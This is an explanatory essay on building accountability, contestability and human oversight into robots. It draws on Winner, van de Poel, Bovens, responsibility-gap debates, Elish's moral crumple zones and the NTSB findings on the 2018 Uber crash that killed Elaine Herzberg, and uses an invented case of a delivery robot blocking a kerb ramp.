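# Designing accountability, contestability and human oversight into robots

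## How a robot acts, who stands behind it and whom it affects

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and moves within them to carry out a task, with some independence from moment-to-moment human control. Araiza-Illan, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *A Roadmap for Responsible Robotics*, take their working definition from the vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization. That definition excludes chatbots and voice assistants, which have no moving body, and machines such as 3D printers, which follow fixed instructions without reacting to their surroundings. Many robots contain no artificial intelligence. Embodied AI, or physical AI, is an AI system that senses the physical world and acts on it through a machine such as a robot or a self-driving car. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, concede that the term is partly marketing, used to set recent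 products apart from decades of ordinary robotics.

Robots now work on pavements, on public roads and in hospitals, among people who had no part in putting them there. This raises a question about power as well as safety. Four democratic values, which govern how people hold power over others and who checks it, are relevant. Accountability means that an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court or a regulator, that can question, judge and impose consequences. Contestability means that affected people can challenge what a system does and get a response that can change the outcome. Human oversight means that people can understand, supervise, override and stop a system while it operates. Public authorisation means that a body answerable to the public has decided whether, where and on what conditions a robot may operate. How far a designer can support any of these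 values depends on how the robot produces a movement and how many people contributed to it.

### From sensor to motor

A small wheeled delivery robot travelling along a pavement towards a road crossing, for example, collects raw measurements from its cameras, laser scanner and wheel sensors. Perception software uses these measurements to estimate where the robot and the kerb are and how a person two metres ahead is moving. This software relies largely on neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on numerical settings called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs are close to the desired ones, so engineers don't have to specify what a person looks like.

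Other software then selects a movement. In one common design, a planner compares candidate paths and picks the one with the lowest total penalty. Engineers set the penalties, with a small one for each second of delay and a far larger one for passing within half a metre of a pedestrian. Newer robots, especially arms and humanoids, increasingly rely instead on a vision-language-action model, a single neural network that turns camera images and verbal instructions directly into robot movements. Perlo and colleagues explain that such a model treats control as next-token prediction. Just as the model behind a chatbot repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text, a vision-language-action model takes in fragments of image and instruction and predicts fragments that stand for small movements, such as closing a gripper or shifting an arm by a centimetre. The robot can then attempt tasks that no programmer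 spelled out, but engineers can no longer look up in the code how much weight a pedestrian's space carries.

What comes out is still only a target, say 0.8 metres per second and a slight left turn. A motion controller converts the target into motor commands. In its simplest form it applies force in proportion to the error,

force = gain × (target speed − measured speed),

and repeats the calculation many times a second, so that the robot holds its speed when the ground begins to slope. For wheeled machines engineers usually write these equations themselves and can prove things about them. Balancing on two legs is much harder, and there training has taken over part of the job: the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026), in *Physical AI*, give trained models for whole-body motor control a chapter of their own. The motors move the body, the sensors register a changed scene,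 and the cycle starts again.

Alongside this loop many robots have a separate safety layer, which can limit or halt movement whatever the planner or model has proposed. It can be as crude as a scanner that cuts motor power when anything enters a fixed zone. A more refined version uses a control barrier function, one of the formal tools that Perlo and colleagues list from earlier robotics research. Engineers define a quantity *h* that stays positive while the robot is safe, for example the distance to the nearest person minus one metre. The layer then lets through only commands that satisfy

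d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*,

where α is a constant that the engineers choose. Suppose α is 0.5 per second and the person is standing still. At three metres the robot may approach at up to 1 metre per second, at two metres at half that speed, and at one metre it may come no closer. An outside inspector can check this rule with pencil and paper. The inspector cannot check from the rule whether the distance is right, since the measurement may itself come from a trained network. The rule is also silent on what the person needs. A robot that has stopped two metres from someone who is waiting satisfies it indefinitely, even if it has stopped in the only way through.

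Engineers can read the planner's costs, the hand-written control equations and the safety rule. They can also print out every weight in the perception network and the vision-language-action model, but there may be billions, and engineers can't read a reason from any single one. For these parts they depend on testing, which leaves a good deal uncovered. Developers train many models in simulation, and Perlo and colleagues describe a persistent "reality gap" between behaviour there and behaviour in the physical world. Good test scores can also mislead. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) point out in *What "Safe Robot" Means* that a robot which makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time makes 100 mistakes a day.

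A mistake in one part of a robot can also lead other parts to act wrongly, even when they work as designed. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, cite a self-driving taxi that dragged a pedestrian across a San Francisco street, for which the operator later paid a multi-million-dollar settlement. The perception software misclassified the situation, so the planner began to pull over when the car should have stayed where it was. Pulling over is sensible after a minor bump, so someone who inspected only the planner might have found nothing wrong with it.

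### The people behind the movement

Each part of the chain has somebody behind it, and they rarely all work for the same organisation.

| Who | Contribution to the robot's action | For a delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier of the AI model | Trains the network that interprets images or proposes movements, and may issue new versions | A software company that may never have tested on this street |
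| Manufacturer | Designs the body, sensors, controller and safety layer, and puts the robot on the market | The firm that fixes the robot's width, weight and top speed |
| Integrator | Fits robot, model, maps and network connection together for a particular setting | The team that loads the pavement map |
| Deployer | Puts the robot to use and sets its working conditions | The delivery company that picks the routes, the hours and the number of robots per supervisor |
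| Remote supervisor | Watches robots from a distance and can help or take control | An employee or contractor at a screen, perhaps in another city |
| User | Gives the robot its task | The customer who orders and the restaurant that loads the food |

One company may fill several of these roles. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving taxi company, develops the driving software and also runs the service. The division of work also changes over a robot's life. Araiza-Illan and colleagues divide that life into design and manufacture, preparation for deployment, updates, operation and maintenance, and want every decision and change in each phase to be traceable to a specific actor. Updates complicate this because an over-the-air update can significantly alter how a vehicle drives, so a vehicle that an inspector approved in March may behave differently in June even if its hardware is unchanged. Perlo and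 colleagues conclude that harm caused by highly autonomous machines will require new rules on liability, the legal duty to compensate for damage.

### What separates robots from software that advises or decides

Someone can, at least in principle, check the output of a program that scores loan applications before anyone acts on it. A robot's output is a movement, which takes effect at once. Yang and colleagues call the consequences of such actions "physically irreversible". This is true of injury, but a robot that puts a cup on the wrong shelf can put it back, and a purely digital decision can make someone lose their home. In an example from Perlo and colleagues, a surgical robot removes a healthy organ by mistake. A court can award the patient money but cannot restore the organ.

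People also have little time to intervene when a robot is about to cause harm. An adult needs roughly a second to notice a hazard and react, in which time a car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 14 metres. A week-long review may still put things right for a loan applicant, but any protection for a pedestrian in front of a moving vehicle must already be built into the vehicle or its operating conditions.

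Customers of a delivery service have at least clicked through its terms, but nearly everyone else on the pavement is a bystander, a person affected by a robot who doesn't own it, doesn't use it and hasn't agreed to its presence. Araiza-Illan and colleagues mention people with pushchairs, children on their own and people with mobility impairments who share the pavement with a pizza delivery robot. Its cameras may record them too. They can't delete the robot as they would an app, and it still takes up space when somebody has switched it off. Bad software also harms people who never agreed to its use, as when a bank's model turns down someone who had no say in its design. But that person usually knows which bank to contact, while someone who meets a robot in the street may not know who runs it.

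Existing work on AI governance is still useful for robots. Yang and colleagues sort its requirements by how well they carry over, using a self-driving car as an example. Rules that limit data collection apply much as they do to any other AI system. The principle of accountability still applies, but the rules must establish who pays for physical injuries as well as leaked information. Functional safety certification, in which an assessor checks that protective functions work reliably even when components fail, has no counterpart in frameworks written for digital AI, though makers of industrial machinery have worked with it for years.

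### How many there are, and where

*Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, a press release of 24 September 2026 from the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's association, puts the worldwide stock of industrial robots in 2025 at 5 million. Factories installed more than 600,000 that year, 59% of them in China. Rachman and colleagues note that most of these machines are built for a single repetitive task, such as spray-painting cars. A chain that runs through a vision-language-action model is therefore typical of where the field is heading, not of the average factory robot.

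Household robots are far more numerous. The federation counted almost 34.2 million consumer robots sold in 2025, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), a reprint of the federation's press release, but these mostly stay in their buyers' homes. Professional service robots meet more strangers. Almost 250,000 were sold in the same year, including 117,500 for transport and logistics. The count rests on a sample of 238 suppliers, and the federation strongly discourages comparison with its earlier reports. It also recorded sales of about 7,000 full-size humanoids, those taller than 140 centimetres, and observed that most current uses are specialised and often need a human to control the robot remotely. Rachman and colleagues cite much faster growth for humanoids, from about 2,500 shipped in 2024 to a projected 82,000 in 2026. The two sets of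 figures probably do not count the same things, so it would be unwise to combine them into one trend.

Figures for public roads are more reliable. Waymo opened its driverless taxis to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026, bringing the service to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Data from the California regulator show 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in that state in September, or about 51,000 a day (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). At that volume, a mishap that occurs once in 100,000 rides would happen about every two days. Nearly half the miles were driven without a passenger, so for much of the distance the only people near the car were bystanders.

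Pavement fleets are smaller but can still get in the way. Serve Robotics had 500 delivery robots in 40 Los Angeles neighbourhoods in August 2026, according to CFi.CN's Chinese-language report *Serve Robotics携手Grubhub拓展机器人配送* (2026). On 31 August 2026 a runner in Chicago filmed several delivery robots from the company Coco bunched together on the pavement. Coco apologised and blamed a deployment error that had made the robots reroute simultaneously as they left their station, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026).

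### A hypothetical example: the blocked kerb ramp

In an invented case, a delivery robot carrying a customer's lunch crosses a side street and starts up the kerb ramp, the short slope that joins the road to the pavement. A group of people is standing at the top. The robot's planner finds no path that keeps the required distance from them, so the robot stops on the ramp. A wheelchair user crossing behind it cannot get past. The kerb on either side is too high to mount, and cars are waiting for the lights to change.

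The robot has done what its designers intended. Its perception software has correctly detected people in front and a person behind, and the safety layer keeps the motors still. The designers treated standstill as the safe state, in which a robot no longer endangers anyone. They were right for most of the pavement, but on this ramp the stationary robot keeps the wheelchair user in the road.

The wheelchair user has no account with the delivery company and cannot tell who operates the robot. The remote supervisor has several other robots on the screen and has not yet looked at this one.

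## Whether a democratic value can be built into a machine

After the incident on the kerb ramp, the robot's manufacturer might promise to build accountability into the next model. That promise makes sense only if four claims hold:

1. Technical objects affect how people hold power over one another.
2. Part of this effect comes from an object's form, and not only from how people use it or from the rules around it.
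3. Designers can choose a form for the sake of a value, so that the object tends to realise that value in use.
4. Accountability is a value for which they can do this.

### Winner's bridges

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner argued that technical things can have political properties. By politics he meant arrangements of power and authority among people, and he described two ways an object can be political. First, a community may settle a contested issue through an object's design, when a different design would have settled it differently. Second, some technologies are inherently political because they require a particular arrangement of power or are at least strongly compatible with one. Winner's clearest example of a requirement is the atom bomb, which any state has to keep under a rigid chain of command. His example of compatibility is solar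 energy, which its advocates say suits local democratic control but does not require it.

Delivery fleets are probably compatible with central control without requiring it. A company that can reroute hundreds of robots from one server will find central control convenient, but the same hardware would work if the city chose the streets. Design choices matter because the technology allows more than one way of organising it.

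Winner's best-known example of such a choice concerns Robert Moses, who directed public works in New York from the 1920s to the 1970s. According to Winner, Moses deliberately had some 200 overpasses on Long Island built too low for twelve-foot buses to use the parkways underneath. In places the clearance was nine feet (2.7 metres) at the kerb. This kept poor and Black New Yorkers, who normally travelled by public transport, from taking the parkways to the public park at Jones Beach, while white car owners could still drive there.

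In *Do Politics have Artefacts?*, the sociologist Bernward Joerges (1999) re-examined the evidence for Winner's story. Winner got it from Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses, and Caro got it from two conversations, one with an engineer who had worked for Moses and one with a regional planner. Joerges knew of no earlier source for the motive. Park authorities across the country barred buses and lorries from parkways anyway, apparently with one exception near Washington, so higher bridges would not have let the buses in. Other routes also led to the beaches, and according to *Politics of Things*, bus timetables show that public transport did reach Jones Beach.

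Joerges concluded that the power of built things lies in their authorisation, the rules about who may legitimately use and control them, and only rarely in their shape. Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper answered him, and he replied in *Scams Cannot be Busted* (1999). Longo and Coeckelbergh (2026) have since re-examined the bridges alongside social media algorithms.

The bridges are poor evidence that a designer can determine a social outcome through a physical structure. But Joerges's general conclusion goes further than his history supports. He mentions reports of buses that were badly damaged trying to pass under the bridges, which no change in the rules would have prevented. Winner also had better examples, which don't depend on anyone intending harm. Pavements, buses and buildings shut many disabled people out of public life, and he blamed this mainly on long neglect. The mechanical tomato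 harvester cost more than $50,000 and suited only large farms. The number of tomato growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. As far as Winner knew, nobody had accused the developers of a plot. Similarly, a kerb without a ramp stops a wheelchair whatever the designer intended, and so does a robot standing on the ramp.

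Winner adds that people have by far the most freedom to choose when they first introduce a technology, before investment and habit have fixed their decisions. Many cities are still at that stage with pavement robots.

### What it takes to embody a value

Winner's examples support the claim that form matters. A promise to build in a value also requires that designers can produce the value they intend. Ibo van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, holds that they can, and draws on an account he developed with his fellow philosopher Peter Kroes. On this account, an artefact embodies a value if its use tends to realise that value because its designers made it to do so. A sea dike embodies safety from flooding. A badly designed pacemaker does not embody well-being, whatever its designers intended, because it fails the patient. A bread knife can kill but does not embody killing, because nobody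 designed it for that.

The definition distinguishes three senses of "a safe robot". Safety is *intended* if the designers aimed for it. It is *embodied* if the robot, used as instructed, tends to avoid hurting people because of how they designed it. It is *realised* if people on actual streets stay unhurt. A single accident doesn't prove that a robot fails to embody safety, since misuse or a freak event may have caused it, and a year without accidents may be luck.

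The remedy depends on what caused the failure. If the instructions told the delivery company to avoid narrow ramps and it sent the robot up one anyway, the company should change its routes, and the design can stay as it is. If the designers wanted to keep ramps clear but their software can't recognise a ramp, they need to redesign the software. If nobody had thought about wheelchair users, the designers have to add a value to their original list.

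That last case is a problem for van de Poel's definition, under which the robot does not embody exclusion because nobody designed it to exclude. Winner would call the robot political because it keeps disabled people out, whatever anyone intended. Dropping the condition about intention would fix this, but then the bread knife would embody killing, and most objects would embody every use that someone might make of them. Defenders of the definition answer that once a harm recurs systematically, designers acquire a duty to design against it, even if they never intended it. If they neglect that duty, the robot fails to embody access. This seems adequate for assigning duties to designers, but the duty arises only after the first few people have been stuck in the road.

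A software update can also remove a tendency that the designers put in, so a robot may cease to embody a value without anyone deciding that it should. Van de Poel therefore calls for monitoring throughout a product's use. He adds that the values themselves may change, as when sustainability became a concern for engineers in the later twentieth century. Muravyov (2022), in *Designing AI, Projecting Democracy*, similarly treats democracy as unfinished rather than as something designers need only protect.

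### Value sensitive design

Value sensitive design is a method for making such choices deliberately. Batya Friedman and colleagues have developed it since the 1980s, originally for human–computer interaction. Friedman, Kahn and Borning, in *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, describe three kinds of investigation, which designers repeat and combine:

- Conceptual investigations establish whom a design affects, what the values at stake mean and how to weigh them against each other.
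- Empirical investigations study the people concerned, through interviews, surveys, observation or experiments. They can show, for instance, that people say one thing and do another.
- Technical investigations examine how existing mechanisms help or hinder a value, or develop new mechanisms that support it.

Their worked example concerns cookies, the small files that websites store on a visitor's computer. In the conceptual work, the researchers broke informed consent down into disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and agreement. They then assessed five years of Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer against these criteria. In 1999, as in 1995, both browsers accepted all cookies by default. The researchers modified the Mozilla browser so that a sidebar showed each new cookie in colour and let the user manage it on the spot. After trials with users, they added a sixth criterion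 to their concept of informed consent, minimal distraction, because people who face constant requests for consent begin to click without reading.

Value sensitive design distinguishes direct stakeholders, who interact with a technology, from indirect stakeholders, who are affected by it without interacting with it. This distinction does not quite fit a delivery robot. Umbrello's *Conceptualizing Policy in Value Sensitive Design* counts bystanders as indirect stakeholders. The wheelchair user on the ramp is a bystander, yet has a more direct encounter with the robot than the customer waiting for lunch. A team that interviewed only customers and restaurants would leave out the person with the most to lose.

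A team also cannot settle every value before the first robot is deployed. *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) separates the values that stakeholders state in advance from those that emerge during interaction, such as fairness, dependency and autonomy, which vary with context and change over time. *RobotValues* (2026), a benchmark for household robots in situations where human values conflict, similarly labels each scenario with values drawn from the reactions of the people involved rather than from a fixed list. Designers still have to judge whether the values people express are worth designing for. Van de Poel observes that discrimination is not, even though some people think it important to treat others differently because of their race or age.

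### From accountability to a requirement

An engineer can't test whether a pavement robot is accountable until somebody has said what accountability requires of it. Van de Poel divides this work into two steps. Conceptualisation clarifies what a value means in general, which affects the design. For example, if privacy means secrecy, a health app should collect as little data as possible, but if it means control, the app needs a screen where patients decide who sees what. Specification then translates the value into norms for a particular setting, and the norms into design requirements. He calls the resulting structure a values hierarchy.

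For the delivery robot, the operator is the actor who must answer to a forum. One possible specification of accountability follows, with invented figures.

| Norm | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| An affected person can find out who must answer | The robot shows the operator's name and its own number in large and raised type, and speaks them when someone presses a button | Strangers to the service, including wheelchair users and blind people, try to identify the operator within 30 seconds |
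| An investigator can establish what happened | The robot records the time, place, cause and software version of every stop longer than 20 seconds, and the operator keeps the record for six months | Testers stage a blocked ramp, and an outsider reconstructs the event from the record |
| The operator explains itself | An employee with authority over routes answers each report within five working days | An auditor files reports unannounced and counts the adequate answers |
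| A forum can impose consequences | The city's permit allows officials to restrict or suspend the service | A lawyer checks the permit, and officials rehearse a suspension |

Only the first two requirements concern the robot itself, and even for those, the operator has to keep the records. The company and the city have to meet the other two. *Designing for Human Rights in AI* (2020) accordingly calls the bottom level of the hierarchy socio-technical requirements, and Umbrello argues that policy should be part of the design process from early on.

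Each step down the table also involves a judgement that no test can check. Someone has to decide whether each norm is an appropriate response to the value and whether the norms together are sufficient. Without the last row, the table would describe only good customer service, because a company could pass every remaining test and answer each complaint politely within five days while still blocking ramps.

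Designers can also read the hierarchy from the bottom up by asking what purpose a requirement serves. Suppose the robot already logs its stops because engineers use the logs to shorten delivery times. The engineers may need the logs for only a week, so the records could be gone by the time someone complains in the second week. To support accountability, the company would need to keep the logs longer and have someone outside the company read them.

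Longer records may intrude on the privacy of everyone the robot passes. Van de Poel lists four ways to handle a conflict between values: find the best overall balance, set a minimum for each value, specify one of them differently, or invent a design that avoids the conflict. The third may resolve much of the conflict here. If the norm is to be able to reconstruct the robot's decision, it may be enough to record the positions of the people around it, without their faces.

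### Whether a machine can contain a relation

A more basic objection, which the requirements in the table don't answer, is that accountability is a relation between an actor and a forum. Both are people or institutions, so nothing inside a robot can amount to accountability, however well it works. *Humanoid Factors* (2026) takes a similar view of humanoid robots, arguing that accountability "cannot be reduced to either software updates or individual user preferences" and needs institutions that define responsibilities and document incidents. Joerges's thesis about authorisation also supports the objection.

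Comparing two hypothetical cities with identical robots makes the objection hard to dismiss. In one city, the operator needs a permit, and officials investigate complaints and can withdraw the permit. In the other, the operator answers to nobody. Because the robots are identical, the difference in accountability can't lie in the machine.

In the same city, one robot model might display a name and number and keep a record of its stops, while another is unmarked and erases its data every hour. The officials have the same powers over both, but with the unmarked robot the wheelchair user may not know whom to report, and the officials have little to examine. A robot's design can therefore make accountability possible or impossible.

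A blank robot makes accountability harder, but usually not impossible. If only one company runs robots in the city, anyone can work out whose robot it was. A passer-by may have filmed the incident, and a law can make the operator pay without proof of what went wrong in the software. Someone with a broken leg may make the extra effort to hold the operator accountable, but someone who waited in the road for two frightening minutes probably won't.

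The reply is therefore partly right. A poorly designed robot can undermine institutions that would otherwise work, but no design can replace institutions that don't exist. Accountability differs from physical safety in this respect. A speed limiter protects a pedestrian even if the company is negligent and the regulator inattentive, whereas a record of the robot's stops helps only if someone reads it and can act on it. Human oversight falls between the two, because a stop button works mechanically but needs a person to press it.

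Van de Poel's definition can accommodate this if it applies to a whole system of machines, people and rules. Such a system embodies accountability if it tends to make the operator answer for its conduct, and does so because of parts designed for that purpose. Not every part has to serve the value. A firm that sells only the robot can therefore promise a machine fit for an accountable service, but cannot promise that the service will be accountable.

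### Supporting accountability and being accountable

People sometimes speak of an accountable robot, but being able to explain its actions does not make a robot accountable. A robot that has stopped on a ramp might truthfully announce that it did so because people are in its way. To be accountable, it would also have to owe someone that explanation and be able to bear the consequences of a bad one. The owner would pay any fine and would lose the robot if it were scrapped. Retraining might prevent a repetition, but the developers decide on that and carry it out.

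With humanoids, the confusion could do real harm. According to *Humanoid Factors*, a humanlike form and expressive behaviour can arouse empathy and moral concern even in people who know they are dealing with a machine. A humanoid that hangs its head and apologises may satisfy an injured person who would otherwise have asked for the manager, and the operator may then never hear of the injury. If the humanoid also gives the operator's name and a way to lodge a complaint, it directs that person to someone who can answer for the injury.

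## Accountability: who must answer for a robot, and to whom

Displaying the operator's name on a robot helps an injured person only if the operator then has to answer for the injury. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, defines accountability as the relation between actor and forum described earlier, in which the actor must explain its conduct and may face consequences. Bovens was writing about European institutions and wanted a definition narrow enough for a researcher to check whether a given body is accountable.

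Suppose the wheelchair user from the blocked ramp complains to the city office that issues permits for delivery robots. The delivery company is the actor and the office is the forum. The company has to explain why its robot stopped on the ramp and justify sending it that way. An official can ask why the remote supervisor took two minutes to notice, decide that the answer is not good enough and restrict the permit. The company would not be accountable to the office if it were free to ignore the complaint, or if the official could do nothing with its reply except file it.

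The model covers informal as well as legal accountability. A forum need not be the actor's employer or client, and courts usually aren't. It also need not impose the consequences itself. Ombudsmen in many countries cannot punish anyone, but a parliament may act on what they find. Bovens therefore writes of consequences rather than sanctions, and he includes the discomfort of having to explain oneself in front of television cameras. Coco's apology for the robots that clogged a Chicago pavement might count as this limited kind of accountability, provided the company felt obliged to explain itself and reporters could press it for answers. Bystanders can't rely on such coverage, because there may be no cameras at the next incident.

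Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* distinguishes accountability as a virtue from accountability as a mechanism. A robot company may be candid and conscientious even if nobody can make it answer for its robots. Bystanders need the mechanism because, unlike customers, they cannot choose whose robots they encounter.

### Responsibility, liability and transparency

People often say "accountable" when they mean responsible, and Bovens notes that languages such as French, German and Japanese have no exact equivalent of the English word. A person is morally responsible for harm if they deserve blame for it, which usually depends on what they knew and what they could control. An engineer who skipped a safety test is responsible for any harm that results, even if nobody finds out. But a minister may be accountable to parliament for a blunder by a civil servant the minister has never met.

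Liability is a legal matter that includes both the duty to compensate and exposure to criminal punishment. An insurer can pay for a broken leg without anyone explaining how the robot broke it, and a private settlement may stop people from asking at all.

Transparency only makes information available. A company could publish every stop its robots make and still answer to nobody, because publishing the information doesn't commit any particular body to examining it. Bovens regards openness as a precondition of accountability, since forums need information. He also distinguishes accountability from consultation, because accountability concerns past conduct. Residents who help choose the robots' routes are taking part in a decision, which is valuable for other reasons.

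### The responsibility gap

A company can owe an explanation, or compensation, for harm that was nobody's fault. Some philosophers expect robots to make harm without fault common. Andreas Matthias gave the problem its name in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they could foresee it well enough and had enough control to prevent it.
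2. A machine that goes on learning in use acts on rules that its manufacturer did not write and its operator cannot inspect.
3. Neither of them can therefore foresee or control what it will do in a particular situation.
4. So neither is responsible for the harm that it does there.
5. The machine is not responsible either, because it is not a moral agent.
6. Nobody is responsible.

Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or live with the gap. In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow argued for giving up autonomous weapons. He imagined one that bombs soldiers who have clearly surrendered. Its programmers may have warned that it would sometimes choose the wrong target, and the commander who ordered the mission did not pick those soldiers. Punishing the machine makes no sense, since it cannot suffer. Sparrow held that an army may fight only if someone can justly take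 responsibility for the deaths it causes, so using such a weapon would be wrong.

The argument's weak point is the step from the second premise to the third, which doesn't specify how precisely someone must foresee a harm. Engineers could not have predicted that a robot would trap this wheelchair user on this ramp, but any of them could have predicted that a robot that stops for people will sometimes stop in a bad place. Similarly, few people would excuse the owner of an aggressive dog for not knowing which visitor it would bite. The second premise also fits many current robots badly. Their developers train a network, fix its weights and release it as a numbered version, so somebody decided that the version was ready.

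This narrows the gap but doesn't close it, because a robot may still cause a kind of harm that nobody foresaw, even after everyone has tested it with reasonable care. A company chose to put the robot to work, so the harm is hard to dismiss as an accident like a lightning strike. Singh (2026) also points out, in *Who Is Liable When an Autonomous Robot Makes a Dangerous Decision?*, that tracing a harmful decision to a specific flaw takes technical skill that courts rarely have. This creates a gap in proof, where somebody may well be responsible but no court can establish who.

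Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), reply that the original argument runs several problems together:

- In a culpability gap, nobody deserves blame for the harm.
- In a moral accountability gap, the people behind a system cannot explain its behaviour to those it affects.
- In a public accountability gap, officials cannot account to the public for what a system does on their watch.
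- In an active responsibility gap, the people who design and use a system don't recognise a duty to prevent harm.

The ramp example shows that one kind of responsibility can be present without another. The company might deserve little blame for the first incident of its kind and still be able to explain it, and from then on it has a duty to prevent a second. Matthias's premises about foresight mainly concern culpability. The other gaps depend heavily on records, laws and job descriptions, which people can change.

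Another reply is to assign responsibility in advance. In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015), Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that a person of high enough rank could agree beforehand to answer for whatever an autonomous weapon does. Strict liability, under which a party pays whether or not it was at fault, has a similar effect in civilian life. According to Singh, an analysis for the European Parliament recommends strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of AI systems.

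This second reply does not narrow the culpability gap, because signing a form does not make anyone blameworthy. It does settle who must explain what happened and who must pay compensation, which is probably what most people hurt by a delivery robot need. But it risks placing responsibility on the person least able to refuse it.

### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist of technology, noticed that after many accidents somebody does get the blame, contrary to the gap argument, and that it is often the person with the least control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) calls this a moral crumple zone. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, a human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its designers.

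One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator. The operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full, and shut off pumps that should have kept running. Newspapers reported human error. Elish doesn't deny the errors, but points out that others had designed the display and that managers had put up with a recurring blockage for weeks.

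Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave at least six massive overdoses in the 1980s. When technicians typed commands quickly, the machine could release radiation while displaying an error that indicated it had not. The manufacturer took the blame, not the technicians. Elish suggests this was partly because only patients' reports of pain could have alerted the technicians to the fault, and partly because the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Moral crumple zones are more likely when an accident makes headlines at once and the operator appears to have had a chance to prevent it.

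Research on attitudes to robots is consistent with this pattern but doesn't prove it. HRI Value Compass' *Equity*, an online review of studies of human–robot interaction, reports that people consistently tend to hold humans more responsible than robots, even when a robot is directly involved. That seems reasonable, but Elish worries about which person they hold responsible.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

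On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo controlled by Uber's experimental driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, was in the driver's seat to supervise the software. Elish discussed the case before the investigations and court proceedings had ended, so the later evidence is a fair test of her concept.

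The fullest account is NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency that investigates accidents. Its investigators reconstructed the last seconds from the car's own data:

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What happened in the car |
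|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle, not in the car's path | The car continued at 71 km/h |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | By turns an unknown object and a vehicle, either stationary or moving along the next lane | No reaction to her |
| 2.6 | A bicycle, not in the car's path | No reaction to her |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | The software planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | A bicycle, directly in the car's path | The software recognised an emergency and suppressed braking for one second |
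| 0.2 | A bicycle, directly in the car's path | An alert sounded as the software began a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | No new classification | Vasquez took the wheel at 63 km/h |

Whenever the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it never detected that she was walking across the road. The designers had also not planned for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

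The one-second suppression was deliberate. Uber's engineers feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently for nothing, and they relied on the operator to deal with real emergencies, but the car gave no alert when the second began. If the maximum braking that they allowed, 7 metres per second squared, could not prevent a collision, the software would not brake hard merely to soften it. A rough calculation indicates what this cost. At 1.2 seconds the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg and travelling at 19.3 metres per second. Under constant braking,

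v² = 19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22,

so the car would have hit her at about 8 metres per second, or 29 km/h. This flatters the brakes, since it ignores the time they need to take hold and a separate limit that Uber had set on how abruptly they could do so.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The companies said that their radars were likely to interfere with each other and that the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and slowed the car to less than 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, got a similar result using a real car and a dummy.

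Vasquez had been streaming a television programme on her phone. She was looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving, and she looked up only a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least slow down. It gave Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators, Herzberg's own crossing of the road, and Arizona's lax oversight of testing.

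The board also described how Uber had made such a lapse likely. People who monitor a machine that nearly always works tend to stop paying attention, which is known as automation complacency. Vasquez had driven this loop 73 times. In the autumn of 2017, Uber had cut the number of employees in each car from two to one, which let it run more cars. Cameras filmed the operators, but managers seldom looked at the footage. Their occasional checks caught 18 operators breaking the rule on phones in less than a year. The division had no dedicated safety manager.

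### Who answered for it

The prosecutor's office in Maricopa County passed the case to Yavapai County because the office had previously taken part in a safety campaign with Uber, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). Sheila Polk (2019), the Yavapai County attorney, wrote in a letter of 4 March 2019 that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", but gave no reasons. She returned the case to Maricopa County and advised that an expert establish what the person in the driver's seat should have seen.

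Maricopa County charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation (Shepardson, 2023, *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty*). Prosecutors charged nobody else. Uber settled with Herzberg's family and ended its testing in Arizona, according to Fortune (2019).

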